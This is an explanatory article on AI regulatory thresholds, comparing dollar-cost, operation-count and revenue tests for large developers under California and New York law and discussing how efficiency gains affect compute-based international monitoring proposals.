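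A dollar threshold also reflects differences in chip time that a count of operations misses. An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit one each count once towards the 10²⁶-operation threshold, although the 8-bit operation takes less chip time. Idle chips and slow reinforcement learning add to the rental cost without adding many operations. Rental cost is therefore a better measure if the aim is to identify developers that commit a lot of resources to one model.

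In a law aimed at dangerous capabilities, a fixed dollar limit would exempt increasingly capable models, because better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability and cheaper hardware lets developers do more operations within the same budget. A fixed limit on operations is also weakened by better training methods, but not by cheaper hardware, and developers can apply it without choosing which cloud provider's prices or type of contract to use.

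Kaplan's disclosure means that most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the legal threshold in California and New York, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan argues, according to Radar Digital, that computation is no longer an adequate guide to a model's capabilities. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4.5 scores 137, while o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with a worse result from its initial training, scores 149. GPT-4.5 was also the most expensive OpenAI training run in Epoch AI's estimates for 2024, so training cost is no better than computation as a guide to capability.

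backslashN worries that the disclosure also undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, called Plan A, would let developers share better training methods openly because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a leading model, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner.

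Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take around 10²⁶ FLOP. The present limit would then be about right for a model of that strength, but another threefold improvement would make it too high.

The revenue test that both states adopted doesn't depend on chip-hours or rental prices, and a company's accounts are easier to check than its training records. But a new company with plenty of investment and few customers could spend a billion dollars training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still not count as a large developer. It would have counted under the original RAISE Act, which set a $100 million threshold for total compute costs.
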